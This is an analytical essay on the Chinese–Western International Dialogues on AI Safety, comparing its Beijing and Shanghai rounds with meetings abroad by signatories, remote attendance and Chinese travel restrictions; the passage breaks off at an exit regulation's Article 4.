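# AI risk dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai compared with meetings on neutral ground

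## Where have the scientists met, and which of those places are neutral?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where senior AI scientists from China and Western countries discuss catastrophic risks from AI. These risks include attackers using AI to build weapons or shut down power grids, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Bengio and Yao both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Every round so far has ended with the participants signing a consensus statement.

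The scientists have met for five rounds, two in Britain, two in China and one in Italy. Because the participants come from rival countries, the usual advice is to meet on neutral ground, a place that neither side sees as giving the other symbolic or practical control. Beijing and Shanghai do not fit that description. A common view is that organisers who meet there gain official legitimacy and better attendance, but the discussion is narrower. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the alternative, and the places outside China may not be neutral either.

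### Official, half-official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort meetings between rivals by who speaks and for whom. In official talks, or track I, government representatives state their governments' positions. *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Associated Press, 2024) describes one such meeting on 14 May 2024, where White House and State Department officials met Chinese envoys behind closed doors to lay out each country's approach to AI.

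A track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting of people from rival countries who speak for themselves and not for their governments. Peter Jones, who has run such meetings and written a handbook on them, defines track II as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations" that aims to help resolve their conflict. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses his definition. Participants may have close contacts in government, and organisers usually hope they do. A track 1.5 dialogue also includes serving officials, who attend in a personal capacity.

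IDAIS is a track II dialogue, but its contact with officials makes the distinction between track II and track 1.5 loose in practice. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads. In Venice, policymakers including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined on the second day. In Shanghai, the scientists met officials after the technical discussions. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers' own account of the first four rounds, also lists an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm and Media Development Authority, a government agency, among the Venice signatories.

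Guest and colleagues expect people from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which they call a quasi-government organisation. The central and Beijing governments fund it, and in 2023 it was one of China's leading developers of advanced models. Guest and colleagues see no clear American equivalent to BAAI. They do not want to exclude anyone for such ties, but they expect the ties to affect how foreigners interpret what Chinese participants tell them, and perhaps to limit what those participants can say.

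One reason for scientists to hold such talks is that governments often don't. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, points out that China and the US went two years after Geneva without a formal dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (roughly, "China and the US should build AI safety together"), says this changed in May 2026, when Donald Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi Jinping to start government talks. The first exchange took place that September in the United States, as part of a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Three of the five IDAIS rounds (Venice, Shanghai and London) took place between Geneva and that exchange.

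Guest and colleagues hope the meetings will spread concern about AI risks, and understanding of them, among people whose decisions matter, and prepare the way for deeper cooperation such as a treaty. International networks of experts seem to have done something similar for nuclear arms control. Developers or officials in each country might also skip safety measures because they wrongly assume the other country will skip them too. A published warning signed by experts from both countries could make that assumption harder to hold.

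Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientists can take some of the politics out of a subject that states define differently, because they work from evidence and are more comfortable than political leaders with admitting uncertainty. China, for instance, ties AI risk more explicitly to sovereignty and social stability, while Canada, the United States, Britain and the EU start from individual rights. But the article also warns that scientific venues are not free of political influence, citing the fights over digital technical standards, and that politicians can co-opt or reframe expert advice for their own purposes, a warning that applies in London as well as in Beijing.

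The scientists' meetings may still be useful alongside renewed government talks. A China-US Focus commentary, written when the official dialogue was new, argues that track 1.5 and track II meetings can push official talks to go deeper and can draw in scientists and companies. R. David Edelman, interviewed in Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue*, has spent seven years in a track II dialogue on AI and national security that is separate from IDAIS.

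### The five rounds

The nonprofit that runs the series is the Safe AI Forum. It works with a different local partner each time.

| Round | Dates | Building | Organiser | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley (the organisers' "IDAIS-Oxford") | October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI | Center for Human-Compatible AI; Ditchley Foundation |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI | Beijing Academy of AI |
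| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI | Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Organisers name only the city | Safe AI Forum | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Safe AI Forum | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

The organisers' website gives 31 October 2023 for the first round, but that is the date of the press release. The release, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), says the meeting took place "earlier this month". CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. For Venice, the website gives 5–8 September, while FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) gives 6–8 September. Both describe a three-day event, so the extra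 day may be for arrivals. The London dates come from *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Tsinghua AIR, the Tsinghua institute that Zhang founded.

A more consequential mistake concerns the first meeting, which took place at Ditchley Park, a country house owned by a foundation. Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice round, writes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that the scientists first met at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre some forty miles away. The two are easy to confuse because the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley at the start of November 2023, and the scientists had timed their statement for it. But the mistake makes a private meeting sound like a side event of a government summit, and so more official and more British than it was.

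Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS, counted five rounds in its June notice, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). By early December 2026 there was no public sign that a sixth had been held or planned.

An American nonprofit has organised every round, wherever the scientists met. FAR.AI, which does research on AI safety, organised the Ditchley round. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* recounts that Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop that meeting and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which began as a project under FAR.AI's legal umbrella. FAR.AI's *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (May 2025) announced that the forum had become independent, with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, on its board. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* describes the group as a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities.

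### The case for neutral ground

Guest and colleagues set out the case for neutral ground in October 2023, before the series had a second round. Their report advises organisers of AI safety dialogues on everything from funding to translation, and on location it passes on four criteria from Jones's handbook:

- The place should offer shared meals and excursions, because people build relationships there.
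- Participants should be able to reach it easily, which covers flights and visas as well as distance.
- It should be comfortable, so that people arrive rested and feel appreciated.
- Ideally it should be neutral, meaning that nobody perceives it as giving one side more symbolic control.

Meeting on neutral ground may allow people to attend who would be unwilling to go to a rival's territory, or whose employers would not let them. Once there, they may feel more comfortable speaking freely. The report names Singapore and Switzerland as suitable places, which each have "fairly good relations with both the US and China".

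The report bases its advice on three kinds of knowledge, and its authors acknowledge the weaknesses of each. They looked for past events that resembled an AI safety dialogue and, after what they call a non-systematic search, chose three: the Pugwash Conferences of Cold War scientists, the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the hazards of recombinant DNA, and a series of East–West workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. They also read practitioners' handbooks on track II, mainly Jones's and one by Heidi and Guy Burgess. Finally, they used their own experience of AI governance, though they admit that little of it involved safety dialogues.

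The advice on neutral ground comes almost entirely from three pages of one handbook, Jones. The handbooks deal mostly with violent conflict, often between groups inside one country. A negotiator from an armed movement has more, and different, reasons to fear the other side's capital than a computer science professor from Toronto does. No one compared meetings on neutral and partisan ground to measure who came or how openly they talked. The advice is a practitioner's rule of thumb that seems sensible, and the report applies it to a new setting with the caveat that organisers may have good reason to depart from it.

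The report recommends neutral ground to encourage candour, but it also suggests that close government ties may limit what Chinese participants can say. If so, meeting in Geneva will not necessarily make them more candid, because they answer to the same institutions wherever they speak. Neutral ground may do more for visitors who would otherwise be speaking in Beijing. The report also recommends the Chatham House Rule, which does not depend on location in the same way. It allows participants to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it or who was there.

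Fynn Heide, one of the report's three authors, soon had the chance to apply it. Heide was then a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, working on technical progress and AI policy in China, according to FAR.AI's profile, *Fynn Heide*. The report is dated 31 October 2023, as is the press release for the Ditchley statement, which lists Heide as press contact. Less than five months later the Safe AI Forum, led by Heide, brought the scientists to Beijing, and in 2025 it brought them to Shanghai, but it has never taken them to Singapore or Switzerland.

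That may not be the reversal it looks like. The report treats a neutral location as an ideal among several practical considerations, and it gives more space to the need for people in both China and the United States to see the dialogue as non-partisan. A series that met only in the West would have trouble being seen that way in China. Taking turns is another way to be fair, since each meeting favours one side but the advantages balance out over several years. It is a guess that the organisers reasoned like this, but the sequence of Britain, China, Italy, China and Britain fits it well.

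### Alignment, symbolic control and entry

"Neutral" has at least three meanings in this advice, and a place can do well on one and badly on another. The first is political alignment, meaning whether the host country is allied with one of the rivals. The second is symbolic control, meaning who appears to own the meeting, based on whose building it is in, whose name is on the invitation and whose officials are at the door. The third is ease of entry, meaning whether people from both sides can get there with similar effort. Jones defines neutral ground by symbolic control, while Guest and colleagues choose their two examples by alignment and list entry as a separate criterion.

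Judged by political alignment, neither Britain nor Italy is neutral, since both were founding members of NATO, the American-led military alliance. Both have still dealt with Beijing. China attended the Bletchley summit at Britain's invitation. Writing about cooperation between Britain and China, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, saw a "surprising convergence" in how China and the West understood the risks of advanced AI. Italy was for several years the only G7 country in China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure investment abroad, but it left in December 2023, nine months before the Venice round.

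Switzerland belongs to no military alliance. Singapore has no alliance with Washington, although it buys American fighter aircraft and lets US Navy ships use its base at Changi. Each country meets the standard of "fairly good relations with both", which is looser than strict neutrality. Chinese institutions seem willing to meet in Geneva. The official talks of May 2024 took place there, and in July 2026 Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance co-hosted an event there for nearly 200 people at a United Nations meeting on AI, according to the institute's own report (I-AIIG, 2026). Its director, Xue Lan, has signed several IDAIS statements.

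Singapore holds its own scientific meetings on AI safety, and Chinese researchers take part. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of an exchange in May 2026, lists people from Huawei, Fudan University and Zhejiang University. One of them, Pan Xudong of Fudan, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai in 2025. Heide contributed to the previous Singapore exchange, in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025). IDAIS has not met in Singapore, which distance or ignorance cannot explain. Perhaps a city that already has such a series has less need of another.

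**Symbolic control.** None of the Western rounds took place in the United States, so no Chinese participant had to travel to the rival country. But the hosts had political or national ties of their own. The Ditchley Foundation says that it works towards "the renewal of democratic societies, states and alliances", though in the same sentence it also promises frank conversations across divides. That is an odd mission for the host of a meeting with scientists from a one-party state. The Berggruen Institute, which owns the Venetian palazzo, has its headquarters in Los Angeles, though it also opened a research centre with Peking University in 2018. The Royal Society is Britain's national academy of sciences.

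The partners in China were closer to the state. BAAI is the quasi-government body described above. Yao, one of the four conveners, is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, one of the two Shanghai partners, so he was in a sense hosting colleagues at home, much as Russell's centre had been a partner at Ditchley. The Beijing meeting was held in a commercial hotel, the Aman Summer Palace, which was arguably more neutral than Ditchley Park. But outsiders tend to look at the city rather than the building. Chatham House called the March 2024 round "a Beijing-hosted high-level dialogue" and didn't mention the American nonprofit that organised it. The phrase may mean only that the meeting was in Beijing, but in diplomatic English "Beijing" also means the Chinese government, and a host gains symbolic control through such wording.

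In Beijing and Shanghai, an American nonprofit worked with Chinese institutions, so both sides shared the hosting. At Ditchley, Venice and London, an American nonprofit worked with American or British institutions. Two of the four conveners were Chinese throughout, which gave the Chinese side some part in the three Western rounds, but no Chinese institution was a partner in any of them. On paper, the meetings in China were therefore more evenly shared than the ones abroad. In practice, even with balanced partners, the Chinese state decides who enters China, which officials attend meetings there and what the press may print.

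**Ease of entry.** Americans and most Europeans can make a short visit to Britain or Italy without a visa, but Chinese citizens need one. Switzerland is no easier than Italy, because both belong to the Schengen area, a group of European countries with a common short-stay visa, so a scientist from Beijing needs the same visa for Geneva as for Venice. Singapore is easier for Chinese scientists, because it and China dropped visas for each other's citizens in February 2024 for stays of up to 30 days. Americans and most Europeans don't need a visa there either. When a meeting is in China, only the foreign participants have to cross a border. Visas are not the only obstacle, since employers and governments also have rules about who may travel where.

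Of the four countries outside China, Singapore comes closest to being neutral in all three senses, with Switzerland behind it on entry. Britain and Italy are not neutral on alignment or entry, and their record on symbolic control is mixed. There may still be practical reasons to meet there. Guest and colleagues note that, among the ten countries that publish the most AI research, India is the only one besides the United States and China that is not a clear American ally. They say this makes it difficult to choose participants, because adding experts from third countries can tilt the discussion against China. It also makes it difficult to choose venues, because the universities, foundations and academies with the interest and money to host such a meeting are mostly in countries allied with the United States.

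IDAIS has met twice in China and three times in countries allied with the United States, but never in the United States itself. Its record therefore lets us compare China with American allies, but not with neutral ground or with the rival's home. If Western participants turn out to have spoken more freely in Venice than in Beijing, the reason could be that Venice was neutral or that it was friendly to them. Chinese participants might have had the opposite experience there. The rounds also differ in year, partner and subject, from red lines for AI developers in Beijing to cyberattacks and biological weapons in London, and five rounds are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the place.

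## Who attends in China and who attends abroad?

The public record of who takes part in IDAIS consists mainly of the names under each statement. In the lists on the series' website, International Dialogues on AI Safety, people at institutions in mainland China account for 4 of the 19 signatories for Ditchley, 13 of 24 for Beijing, 11 of 31 for Venice and 15 of 32 for Shanghai.

| Signatories | Ditchley (2023) | Beijing (2024) | Venice (2024) | Shanghai (2025) |
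|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainland China** | **4** | **13** | **11** | **15** |
| Universities | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| State-affiliated institutes | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Companies | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Former officials | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other organisations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Elsewhere** | **15** | **11** | **20** | **17** |
| Universities | 10 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Companies | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Officials, serving or former | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
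| Think tanks and other bodies | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Organisers | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| No affiliation listed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **19** | **24** | **31** | **32** |

Other sources mostly agree with these totals. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, names the same 19 people for Ditchley. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, counted 24 signatories for Beijing in the spring 2024 issue of its newsletter, AI Safety in China.

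A second list, on FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, adds Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum to Ditchley and Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song to Venice. Zhang's absence from the main list looks like a mistake, because he is one of the four conveners and his own institute's notice on the round, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), places him in Venice. Including Zhang and Song brings the mainland count for Venice to 12 of 33.

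Attendance in London can't be broken down in the same way, because the text of the Tsinghua IIIS notice names only the four conveners, two from China and two from elsewhere, and mentions "numerous other" researchers without naming them.

Sorting attendees by type sometimes required judgement. Tang Jie is listed under companies as chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models, though he is also a professor at Tsinghua. Sam Bowman, who works at the American AI company Anthropic and at New York University, is also listed under companies. Andrew Yao and two Tsinghua colleagues are listed under universities, though they also work at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute and is based at Nanyang Technological University, is listed there too. The state-affiliated institutes are BAAI, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the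 Shanghai AI Laboratory and an academy under the industry ministry. China's leading universities are also public, so the state-affiliated row is a poor measure of how close attendees are to the government.

The count is by employer, not nationality, so Xin Chen, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich who signed three of the four statements, counts as foreign.

### What changes with the place

On these figures, Chinese participation more than tripled between Ditchley and Beijing. But Ditchley was the first meeting in the series, and the organisers may have known fewer people in China then. Venice is a better comparison because it took place six months after Beijing and ten months before Shanghai.

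The raw shares also exaggerate the difference, because five of the organisers' own people signed in Venice and only two in Beijing. Without organisers, and with Zhang and Song added to Venice, people at mainland institutions made up 59% of signatories in Beijing (13 people), 43% in Venice (12) and 54% in Shanghai (15). Venice had one fewer mainland signatory than Beijing, the round before.

The location had more effect on which people signed, and many signed only on their own side of China's border. Over the four rounds, 25 people from mainland institutions signed at least one statement. Ten of them signed both in China and abroad, thirteen only in China, and two only abroad. Among the 28 signatories from elsewhere who were not organisers, thirteen signed both in China and abroad, eleven only outside China, and four only in China.

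**Companies.** Five of the thirteen who signed only in China came from companies, and four of those five signed in Beijing:

- Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu
- Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok
- Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI, which works on AI security
- Tian Suning, chairman of the telecoms software company AsiaInfo

AI Safety in China found the signatures of Zhang Peng and Li Hang notable because neither had previously expressed much concern about the most severe risks. It also noted that the statement has no binding requirements, so signing it did not commit their companies to any particular safety measure. Still, the people running a company can change what it does, and a meeting of only professors would not have reached them directly.

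All four companies have their headquarters in Beijing. A chief executive can spare a day across town much more easily than most of a week in Italy, and this may explain the turnout better than the politics of a Chinese venue. In Shanghai the number of Chinese company signatories fell to two, Tian Tian and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Shanghai developer StepFun. Zhipu also signed abroad, through Tang Jie in Venice, so foreign meetings weren't closed to Chinese companies.

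Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, or from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed any of the four statements at either kind of venue. Bowman was the only signatory employed by a Western AI developer. He signed in both Venice and Shanghai, which is some evidence that a Chinese venue alone doesn't keep American companies away, though he is only one person.

The lists also vary with the city and the partner institution, and much of the Chinese group changed between the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. BAAI, the partner in Beijing, supplied three of the thirteen mainland signatories there and two in Venice, but none in Shanghai. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the first three statements, is also missing from the Shanghai list. Seven of the fifteen mainland signatories in Shanghai had posts at the two local partners or at Fudan University,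 which is also in the city.

The Shanghai round added a different kind of institution, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its staff are closer to the routine work of regulation than university professors are. Two of them signed in Shanghai: Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, and Hu Naying. Both also have roles in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of Chinese AI companies and research bodies. In spring 2024, CAICT and Concordia AI, whose founder, Brian Tse, also signed in Shanghai, were collecting examples of good safety practice from Chinese companies through the alliance. Neither Wei nor Hu signed at Ditchley, Beijing or Venice. CAICT is based in Beijing, so proximity doesn't explain why they signed in Shanghai but not in Beijing.

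**Foreign officials and policy people.** The foreign group also varied by location. In Beijing, every foreign signatory who was not an organiser had a university post. The signatories in Venice included former Irish president Mary Robinson; Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar; Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the committee writing European technical standards for AI; and the Singaporean official Ong Chen Hui. Those at Ditchley included Karine Perset of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's Office for AI. None of these six signed in China.

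It is unclear whether European policymakers would have attended a meeting in China. An organiser who wants them there will invite them to the European meeting, and nobody has published the invitation lists. The organisers, the guests or the guests' employers may have made the choices that led to this pattern. Whatever the reason, meetings in China have put scientists in touch with Chinese company heads and regulators, while the Venice meeting did more to put them in touch with foreign ones.

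### Fu Ying, Xue Lan and the rest of the core

Yao, Bengio, Russell and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, signed all four statements. So did Ya-Qin Zhang, if the longer Venice list is right. Four more people signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements: Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks; Robert Trager of Oxford; Xue Lan of Tsinghua; and Fu Ying.

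Fu is the most politically experienced of the Chinese participants. She is a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, and by the time of the Venice meeting she was director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. She is not among the Ditchley signatories. The series' website gives her no title, although nearly everyone else has one, and its account of the Shanghai round places her among the governance experts.

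Fu speaks only for herself at these meetings, but she knows how the Chinese foreign ministry works and what language its officials will accept, which few computer scientists do. Foreign participants may also take her signature as a sign that the government at least does not oppose the text. That would be a reasonable guess, though a retired official can hold views that her former ministry does not share. Robinson had a somewhat similar role in Venice, though a less directly relevant one, since Ireland plays no large part in the competition between the United States and China.

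Xue is closer to Chinese policy on AI in particular. He directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and is dean of Schwarzman College, the university's programme for international graduate students. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), he spoke at a public meeting in Washington on 30 April 2026, eleven days after the London round ended. Senator Bernie Sanders convened and chaired the meeting.

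Fu and Xue signed the statements from both the Beijing and Italy meetings, but neither was in Italy, so signatures alone don't show who attended in person.

### Signing and attending

According to a 2024 notice from Tsinghua AIR, Fu, Xue and Zeng Yi all took part in the Venice discussions remotely, which the signatory lists don't show. At most nine of the twelve signatories from mainland institutions can therefore have attended in person. The three remote participants included the former vice minister and one of China's best-known advisers on AI governance. The notice gives no reason for their remote participation. They may have faced obstacles to travel, or they may have been too busy for a long trip.

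Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang went to Venice, where they were photographed with Russell and Bengio. Zhang HongJiang, BAAI's founding chairman, was photographed there with Hadfield. The Chinese scientists with the closest ties to the series therefore travelled, while the people best placed to take its conclusions to the government stayed in China.

Western participants also joined remotely when the meeting was in China. Gu Yu's *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (2025), a report for Huanqiu, the website of the Chinese edition of Global Times, marks Bengio as "remote" at the Shanghai round, in a sentence that names Hinton, Yao and Russell without that label. Bengio, a founder of the series and the chair of the main international scientific report on AI safety, was therefore not in the room in Shanghai, although his name is third on the statement.

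It is unclear whether Hinton attended the Beijing meeting in person. He signed the Beijing statement of March 2024, and the organisers describe him as one of the scientists who worked on it during the event. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* also names him among those attending. But his visit to Shanghai in July 2025 appears to have been his first to China. If so, he joined the Beijing discussions by video or only endorsed the text.

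The organisers' accounts don't show who attended in person, because they use the same wording for people in the room and people on a screen. FAR.AI's account of Venice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, names both Hinton and Xue as taking part, but Xue was certainly remote and Hinton may have been too. For most other signatories there is no evidence either way. One exception is Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, who attended in Beijing according to the news site Silicon UK.

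The conveners' attendance is better documented for London. A group photograph shows all four in the front row, and Tsinghua AIR names Yao and Zhang among the scientists who gathered at the Royal Society. Yao and Zhang are known to have attended at least two of the three rounds abroad in person, those in Venice and London.

Some people attend without signing. According to a notice from Tsinghua AIR, more than 20 experts attended the Ditchley meeting of 18 to 20 October 2023, and only some of them signed. In Shanghai, the organisers list Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent attendee. His laboratory was a partner for the meeting and two of its researchers signed, but Zhou did not, perhaps because a director's signature would have looked like a commitment by the whole institution. In Beijing, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, met the scientists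 on the second day and did not sign either.

The signatory lists can therefore omit people who attended and include people who didn't. It may never be possible to correct them fully, because organizers can't publish a complete attendance list for a round held under the Chatham House Rule, and signing is the only form of participation that everyone has agreed to make public.

Joining by video perhaps matters little for the wording of a statement, since a remote participant can argue over a sentence and sign the result. But remote participants miss the shared meals that Jones recommends, as Fu, Xue and Zeng did in Venice and Bengio did in Shanghai. They also miss conversations in the corridor, where people who disagree in public can find out how firm the disagreement is. Anyone who judges a venue by its signatures will therefore overestimate what the distant side got out of the meeting.

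### Did British officials sign in Beijing?

AI Safety in China includes "UK government officials" among the signatories of the Beijing statement. If that were true, serving officials of a NATO country would have signed a text in Beijing, taking the meeting well beyond track II.

The lists don't support it. Both the series' website and FAR.AI's page name the same people for Beijing, apart from McGurk, and none of them has a British government title. The two signatories at British universities, Trager and Ord, were both at Oxford. The newsletter's total of 24 matches the number on the website, so the organisers probably didn't remove any British names later.

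The website shows people's later job titles, not the ones they held when they signed. Hinton's entry under the March 2024 statement includes the Nobel Prize he won that October, and Hadfield is listed as a professor at Johns Hopkins, although the organisers' text about the same meeting places her at Toronto. The entry for a signatory who had a temporary or advisory post in the British government in March 2024 may therefore no longer mention it. But the newsletter more likely made a mistake. It may have mixed up the rounds, since Khareghani, who had run a British government office, signed at Ditchley. The officials at the Beijing meeting were Chinese, according to a news report carried by Today in the Markets.

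### Can Singapore draw the same people?

If Chinese policy figures are reluctant to travel to Europe and Western ones to China, a third country might attract both. Singapore's 2025 and 2026 conferences on AI safety research partly tested this. Each produced a document called the Singapore Consensus, with a long list of contributors.

The 2025 planning committee overlapped heavily with IDAIS. Its members included Bengio, Russell, Song, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, all of whom have signed IDAIS statements. Contributors that year included Minlie Huang and Rongwu Xu of Tsinghua, neither of whom signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, as well as Trager and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum. For 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute lists Xiao Yajun of Huawei and Yuejin Du of Zhejiang University, besides Pan Xudong.

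Huawei's participation in Singapore is striking because the company has been under American sanctions since 2019, supplies many of the chips that Chinese developers now rely on, and had no signatories to any of the first four IDAIS statements. Meetings in Singapore can evidently attract Chinese researchers from leading universities, as well as at least one company that IDAIS had not reached in Beijing or Shanghai.

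Timing and location partly explain this turnout. The 2025 conference took place in Singapore in the same week as ICLR, one of the largest academic conferences on machine learning, which had brought hundreds of researchers from China and the West to the city. Attracting as many people to a meeting that required a special trip would be harder.

The conferences also require less commitment from participants. The 2026 document surveys research problems in areas such as risk assessment and the development of trustworthy systems, and its contributors endorse the view that these problems deserve work. IDAIS signatories call on governments to take actions such as prohibiting certain systems or creating an international body. A researcher at a Chinese company or state institute may find the survey much easier to approve. Like the IDAIS signatures, the contributor lists are imperfect evidence of who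 attended, since a person can serve on a committee or comment on a draft without going to Singapore.

Xue's place on the 2025 planning committee shows that a senior Chinese policy adviser will publicly support a project in a third country, as he also did from a distance for Venice. A better test of Singapore as a venue would be whether Fu Ying, or the head of a company such as Zhipu, would fly there for three days of private discussion with Hinton and Bengio. IDAIS hasn't held a round there, so nobody knows whether they would attend. Nobody knows whether Western officials would either, though they would presumably find Singapore easier to justify to their employers than Beijing.

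## What stops people from travelling to each place?

The scientists who joined the Venice and Shanghai meetings by video may not have faced any obstacle to travel. Fu Ying, at least, was able to visit Europe in February 2025, five months after the Venice meeting, when she sat on a panel with Bengio in Paris before France's AI summit. Travel rules have tightened since then, mainly in China and mainly for people who work at AI companies.

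### What a Chinese participant needs

A professor at a public university such as Tsinghua first applies to the university's international office, which normally asks for an invitation letter, an itinerary and a source of funding. A work trip counts as official travel by an employee of a state institution and usually requires a separate public-affairs passport, which the university or a government foreign affairs office keeps between trips. Since 2016, professors' research trips have not counted towards the caps on foreign travel that apply to officials. Finally, the professor needs a visa if the host country requires one.

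A ministry official takes the same steps but has less freedom. The caps do apply, superiors must approve the purpose of the trip, and the ministry often holds the official's private passport too. State-owned companies often hold their senior executives' private passports as well.

Researchers at private companies used to face the fewest obstacles. They needed leave from a manager, their own passport and a visa, although some AI engineers also had to report their travel plans to the authorities.

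No Chinese university or ministry is known to have refused anyone permission to attend an IDAIS round, and Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were able to go to London in April 2026. This is weak evidence about everyone else, because a person who doesn't get permission will probably tell the organisers that the dates don't work.

### Warnings in 2025, approvals in 2026

At the end of February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might give away confidential information about China's progress, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, according to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), a Reuters summary of the report. The second fear has a precedent, since Canadian police arrested Huawei's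 chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, in 2018 at Washington's request.

GZERO Media (2025) describes warnings against travel to the United States from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters. The warnings were advisory and did not ban travel. They applied only to the United States, where IDAIS has never met.

The restrictions that Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 go further, because they cover all foreign travel. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg article, describes government agencies telling startup founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they need approval before going abroad. The authorities choose people by their importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer. Bloomberg's anonymous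 sources could not say how many people the restrictions cover. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

The evidence is stronger that these researchers need approval to travel than that they must also hand over their passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports, crediting Bloomberg, that top researchers must give their passports to their employers. But the text that ThePrint reprinted mentions employers holding passports only at state-owned companies.

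In September Bloomberg reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need permission even for a short trip, according to accounts of the article by the Taiwanese site Newtalk and the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Officials plan to add more people over time. Newtalk adds that this is not a blanket ban, and that the family rule may not apply to everyone on the list. Including children suggests that Beijing is worried about people leaving for good as well as about what they might reveal at a conference.

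The IDAIS participants most likely to be affected are those who joined in Beijing and Shanghai, such as the heads of Zhipu and StepFun. There is no public report that any IDAIS signatory is on the list, or that the authorities have stopped anyone on it from attending a scientific meeting.

### When China can stop someone from leaving

The evidence for the approval system comes from anonymous reports, but China also published a new exit and entry regulation in July 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced that Premier Li Qiang had signed it. The regulation took effect on 15 September.

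Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text of the first seven articles in Chinese and English. Two parts of Article 4 matter most to scientists:

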